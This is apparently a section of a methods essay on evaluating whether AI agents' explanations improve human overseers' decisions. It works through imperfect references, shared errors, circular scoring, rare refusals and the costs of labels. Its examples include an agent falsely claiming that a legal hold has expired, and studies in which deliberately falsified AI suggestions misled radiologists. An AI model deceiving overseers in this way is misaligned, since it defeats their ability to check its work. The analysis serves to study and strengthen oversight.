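Suppose a manager must approve or refuse a request, and she is right with probability q. The reference is wrong with probability e, regardless of whether she is right. They agree if both are right, which has probability q(1 − e), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)e, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same answer. Therefore

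agreement = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + q(1 − 2e).

Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct decisions from 60 to 80 percent. If the reference's error rate e is 10 percent, agreement with the reference rises from 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 58 percent, to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 74 percent. The measured gain is 16 points instead of 20. Every true difference shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 here. At an error rate of 50 percent the factor is zero, because the reference is then no better than a coin toss.

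The number of decisions needed to detect a difference is proportional to the inverse square of its size. When the difference shrinks from 20 to 16 percentage points, the experimenter therefore needs 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many decisions. Rates of 58 and 74 percent also vary slightly more from sample to sample than rates of 60 and 80 percent, because they are closer to 50 percent, and this raises the factor to about 1.70.

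An experimenter who knows e can correct for the shrinkage by calculating (agreement − e)/(1 − 2e). With 74 percent agreement and e = 0.1, this gives 0.64/0.8, or 80 percent. The correction restores the size of the effect but not the lost precision, because it magnifies the random variation by the same factor. Still, independent errors do not on average make a useless explanation look helpful.

### When the manager and the reference share mistakes

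Let a be the manager's error rate and j the chance that she and the reference are both wrong on the same query. The chance that both are right is 1 − a − e + j, because subtracting the two error rates counts the joint errors twice. Adding the chance that both are wrong gives

agreement = 1 − a − e + 2j.

Suppose the manager is wrong on 20 percent of queries and the reference is wrong on 10 percent. If their mistakes are independent, j is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent, and agreement is 74 percent as before. If she is wrong on every query that the reference gets wrong, j is 10 percent and agreement is 90 percent, although she is still right on only 80 percent of queries.

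| Out of 100 queries | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
| Only the reference wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Only the manager wrong | 18 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Agreement | 74 | 90 |

Agreement with the reference overstates her accuracy whenever she shares more than half of the reference's errors. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) studied the same problem in medical testing in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*. They showed that independent reference errors make any useful test look worse or leave its score unchanged, while shared errors can raise the score. The two effects can cancel, and if the errors overlap enough, the test looks better than it is.

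Shared errors can also make an explanation appear to improve accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose managers without an explanation are right on 80 percent of queries and their mistakes are independent of the reference's, so they agree with the reference on 74 percent. The explanation leaves their accuracy unchanged but changes which mistakes they make, so that they now repeat all of the reference's errors. Agreement rises to 90 percent, a gain of 16 points, which is the same apparent gain as from the explanation that raised accuracy from 60 to 80 percent.

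### Experts who read the same explanation

The experts who write the reference can make the same mistake as the overseer if they read the explanation being tested. For example, if the agent falsely claims that the hold has expired, and the manager and the experts both believe it, the experimenter wrongly records the decision as correct and the explanation as helpful.

Experts will catch some, but not all, of the false claims that a manager would believe. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures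 were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before seeing an AI system's. They then changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. Making their own estimate first may have protected them from wrong advice. But the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the figure understates how often wrong advice misled them.

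Better-supported explanations may make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with it. When the model's advice came with a citation that supported it, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without such a citation. But physicians resisted incorrect advice only 35 percent of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 92 percent when it didn't. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a panel that reads a well-documented explanation from an agent could be misled in the same way.

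*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) directly measured how showing annotators a model's suggestions affects the model's score. Its 410 annotators labeled texts, and those who first saw a language model's suggestions gave labels closer to those suggestions. The model's F1 score on some labels was up to 0.56 higher against these annotations than against annotations from people who had seen no suggestions. The tasks were subjective, which probably left more room for influence than a question about what a register contains.

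Paying experts to review the agent's answer may not help if disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Using a second AI model instead of experts risks what *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) calls circular validation. Two models may make the same mistake even without seeing each other's answers.

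### References that depend on the answers they score

Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging*, reviewed studies of AI systems that detect abnormalities in brain scans. They assessed 5,734 papers in full and found 16 that met their standards for realistic test data. In one of the 16, the researchers used the tested AI system's output to help set the reference. Agarwal and colleagues kept this study in the review but excluded it from the combined estimate of accuracy, because they considered a circular reference a fundamental flaw. Outside brain imaging, *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* rated 3 of 29 studies at high risk of bias from their reference standards, mainly because the people who set the reference were not blinded.

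A reference can also become circular without anyone on the panel seeing an AI system's output. Suppose an experimenter compares the manager's decisions with a first reference and asks a second expert, who is always right, to settle only the disagreements. In the example with independent mistakes, the manager and the first reference disagree on 26 of 100 queries. The second expert finds that the manager was right and the reference wrong on 8 of these, so agreement rises from 74 to 82 percent. This exceeds the manager's true accuracy of 80 percent because she and the first reference were both wrong on 2 other queries, which nobody reviewed.

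Subtil and colleagues call this procedure discrepant analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating a test's accuracy, because the answers under evaluation help determine the reference. Subtil and colleagues nevertheless found that it comes closest to the truth in some conditions, as it does here, since 82 is closer to 80 than 74 is. But it cannot correct shared errors. In the example with 90 percent agreement, the manager is wrong in all 10 disagreements, so the second expert confirms the reference each time and the 10 shared errors remain.

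*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinicians also review a random sample of the agreements, without knowing the AI system's verdict. In the example, 10 of the 90 agreements are wrong, so a random sample of 45 would contain 5 errors on average. The review works only if the reviewer can recognize the errors, which may require a different source from the one that misled the manager and the first expert.

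### One experiment scored against two references

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the choice of reference can matter. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to decide whether 50 knee x-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this once with an AI system's help and once without, 28 days apart. The x-rays came from a public repository, which labeled 25 of the knees healthy and 25 diseased. The researchers chose the images so that the AI system matched these labels only 70 percent of the time.

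For a second reference, one radiologist and two trainees graded the images without seeing the repository's labels, the AI system's predictions or the students' answers. They discussed the cases they disagreed on. The panel graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful, between healthy and diseased, so the main analysis scored only the other 27.

| Reference | Images scored | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
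|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The AI system clearly helped when students were scored against the repository's labels, but the gain was half as large and could easily be due to chance when they were scored against the panel's. The higher accuracy on the 27 images is also unimpressive, because a student who called every knee diseased would have scored 77.8 percent.

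Part of the change in significance comes from using about half as many images. Help from the AI system multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.23 under the repository's labels and by 1.16 under the panel's, so the estimated effects are close. On the 27 images, the gain was not significant under the repository's labels either. But sample size does not explain the whole change, because the gain also shrank when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images. When they counted the doubtful images as healthy, the odds hardly changed (a factor of 1.02). When they counted them as diseased, the factor was 1.11, which was not significant. The benefit was therefore clear only under the repository's labels for the images that the panel could not classify.

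Baltay and colleagues tested whether the AI system had learned the repository's mistakes, since it had learned from other images with labels from the same repository, and found no evidence that it had. The AI system matched the repository's label on 61 percent of the 28 images that the panel graded differently, and on 82 percent of the other 22. If it had learned the repository's mistakes, it should have matched the repository's label more often on the disputed images. The test is weak, however, because the researchers had fixed the AI system's mix of errors when they chose the images.

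The panel was not clearly the better reference. Before discussion, its chance-corrected agreement on the full grading scale was only 0.18, and its grades were higher on average than the repository's. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the conclusion changed with the reference. Some secondary results changed too. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate by the repository's labels, but not by the panel's.

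### Rare refusals

Overall agreement is especially uninformative when an overseer should refuse only a few queries. Suppose she should refuse 2 percent of 10,000 queries, and the reference correctly refuses 90 percent of these but wrongly refuses 3 percent of the rest.

| Correct answer | Reference refuses | Reference approves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse (200 queries) | 180 | 20 |
| Approve (9,800 queries) | 294 | 9,506 |

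Of the reference's 474 refusals, 294 (about 62 percent) are wrong. Harmless queries far outnumber dangerous ones, so wrongly refusing a small share of them produces more refusals than correctly refusing most of the dangerous ones. For the same reason, most deaths that a single reviewer labels "preventable" are mislabeled.

A manager who made no mistakes would refuse 180 of these 474 queries, so she would seem to catch only 38 percent of the dangerous requests. Overall, she would agree with the reference on 96.9 percent of queries. A manager who approved everything without reading would agree with it on 95.3 percent, only 1.6 points less.

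An invented example by Abou Mrad and colleagues shows that an AI judge can catch most unsafe clinical notes or none of them at the same level of agreement with clinicians. The judge checks 100 notes and agrees with clinicians on 90. It passes five unsafe notes and flags five safe ones. If 50 notes are unsafe, it catches 90 percent of them. If only five are unsafe, it catches none. An experimenter should therefore report managers' overall agreement, the number of queries they should have refused, and the share of those they did refuse.

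A second reference can remove most of the wrong refusals with little extra work. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and the final answer is "refuse" only if both refuse. The second reference then has to judge only the 474 of the 10,000 queries that the first refused. It confirms 162 of the correct refusals and about 9 of the wrong ones, so the share of refusals that are wrong falls from 62 to 5 percent, but the combined reference misses 38 dangerous queries instead of 20. Unlike discrepant analysis, this procedure doesn't use the manager's answers to decide what to review. It assumes that the two references make independent mistakes. If both consult a register that still lists expired holds, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

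### Choosing between a cheap reference and an accurate one

Because the number of decisions needed grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², an experimenter can compare references by price. Each decision requires a label, meaning a reference judgment, and a session in which an overseer considers the query. If errors are random, the best reference is the one with the lowest value of

(label cost + session cost) / (1 − 2e)².

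The table compares a $10 label that is wrong 20 percent of the time with a $100 label that is wrong 5 percent of the time. These prices are illustrative. The table also includes a majority vote of three $10 labels, which would be wrong 10.4 percent of the time if their errors were independent.

| Cost of an overseer's session | One $10 label | One $100 label | Vote of three $10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
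| $50 | 60/0.36 = 167 | 150/0.81 = 185 | 80/0.627 = 128 |
| $100 | 110/0.36 = 306 | 200/0.81 = 247 | 130/0.627 = 207 |

Of the two single labels, the cheaper one is the better value when a session costs $50 and the more accurate one is when it costs $100, with the break-even point at $62. Accuracy matters more when sessions are expensive because a wrong label also spoils the session. The rule leaves out the small change in random variation described earlier. Including it for a rise from 60 to 80 percent makes the two labels almost equal in value at $50.

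The vote of three wins in both rows, but if some queries mislead all three labelers, the $100 expert may be the better purchase.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied a different problem: how to spend a fixed number of labels to find out which of two AI classifiers is more accurate. They proved that, for large budgets, it is best to collect one label per item instead of voting. This is partly because a vote of three can raise the factor 1 − 2e by at most half, which is worth at most 1.5², or 2.25, times as many items, but it uses three times as many labels. Their result assumes that additional items cost almost nothing, and they name expensive items as an exception. In a deference experiment, every additional item requires another session. At the prices in the table, the vote is worth buying once a session costs more than about $17.

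Experiments on human ratings mostly favor spreading labels across items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a fixed budget across items did better in all 15 simulated settings, significantly so in 14. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that fewer items with more ratings each can make results easier to reproduce when the analysis accounts for rater disagreement. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that the same rater's habits affect many items. Allowing for this on one dataset raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100. An experimenter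 with only three lawyers should therefore not treat their judgments on 500 queries as 1,500 independent opinions.

A researcher can also show one query to many managers and spread the cost of its label across their sessions. With 20 managers per query, a $100 label costs $5 per session. But if that label is wrong, the researcher scores all 20 managers backwards, so 20 sessions on one query are worth less than 20 sessions on different queries.

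None of these calculations applies to systematic bias, which does not shrink with more data. In the example of shared mistakes, the manager is right 80 percent of the time and agreement is 90 percent. Increasing the sample from 100 decisions to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the agreement rate from 3 points to 0.3, but the estimate still centers on 90 percent, so the researcher only becomes more confident in the wrong number. Dorner and Hardt describe a worse case, in which label errors favor the less accurate of two classifiers so strongly that the more data the researcher collects, the more likely they are to choose it.

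### Repairs and what they assume

A second reference can reveal how often the first is wrong. If two equally accurate references make independent mistakes and agree on 82 percent of queries, each is wrong 10 percent of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But if they make all the same mistakes, they agree on every query and both look perfect. The second reference should therefore use different evidence where possible. For example, one expert could read the hold register while another asks the lawyers who issued the hold.

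Repeated ratings by the same judge or similar judges remove careless mistakes only if those mistakes vary from one reading to the next.

Statistical models can estimate accuracy without any error-free reference. The usual one is a latent class model, which treats the correct answer as unknown and infers the error rates from the pattern of agreement among at least three raters. A simplified version shows how. Suppose each rater errs equally often on queries that deserve approval and queries that deserve refusal, and let r be 1 minus twice a rater's error rate. If two raters' mistakes are independent, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their r values. For a manager M and two references, 1 and 2, this gives

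r_M² = (2A_M1 − 1)(2A_M2 − 1) / (2A_12 − 1),

where A is the agreement rate of each pair. If the manager agrees with each reference on 74 percent of queries and the references agree with each other on 82 percent, r_M² is 0.48 × 0.48/0.64, or 0.36. Her r is therefore 0.6 and her error rate is 20 percent, which is correct.

The model fails if all three read the same false explanation. Suppose both references are wrong on the same 10 percent of queries, and the manager is wrong on those and another 10 percent. She agrees with each reference on 90 percent of queries, and the references always agree with each other. The formula now gives r_M² = 0.8 × 0.8/1, or 0.64, so her estimated error rate is 10 percent instead of the true 20, and the estimate for both references is zero instead of 10. More elaborate models allow for shared mistakes, but Subtil and colleagues cite work showing that models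 with different assumptions about those mistakes can fit the same data equally well and yet give different estimates of accuracy.

A more cautious approach, called partial identification, is to report a range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) applies it to rapid tests for COVID-19. In the yes-or-no case, the formula for shared errors implies that a manager's true accuracy differs from her agreement rate by at most e, the reference's error rate, however much her mistakes overlap with the reference's. If she agrees with the reference on 90 percent of queries and the reference is wrong on 10 percent, she is right on 80 to 100 percent. For a difference between two groups, the margin doubles, so an apparent gain of 16 points could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 36, even before allowing for chance.

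The range requires no assumption about independence, but the researcher has to know e. She could estimate it by giving the panel invented queries whose answers she has fixed herself, if the panel errs as often on real queries as on invented ones. The range is narrow only when e is small, so when she cannot rule out shared errors, an accurate reference is worth more than the cost rule implies.

The constructions differ in where such errors are likely to come from and in what it costs to prevent them:

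| Construction | Facts | Inference | Values | Typical bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of domain experts | Case file and the experts' knowledge | Training and discussion | The experts', unless they use the overseer's ratings | Priorities common in the profession, or a misleading source that all of them read | Specialists' time and adjudication |
| Independent judge with all the materials | Everything true at the time | The judge's own, without a deadline | The judge's, unless given the overseer's ratings | Hindsight if the outcome leaks, and misreadings | Hours or days per case |
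| The same overseer deciding again | Everything true at the time | Her own, including any skill gap | Her own | Loyalty to her first answer | A second session, with the action blocked until then |
| Calculation from the overseer's priorities | Experts' estimates | A formula | Her stated ratings | Considerations missing from the list | A survey of overseers plus experts' time |
| Hidden-passage test | The passage | Careful readers' votes | Not measured | Too many clear questions, if readers must be unanimous | Writing and checking questions ($9.10 each for QuALITY) |
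| Task with set facts and payoffs | Set by the experimenters | Calculated | Assigned by the experimenters | Participants who decide by other values, and cases simpler than real ones | Design and checking in advance, then little per decision |
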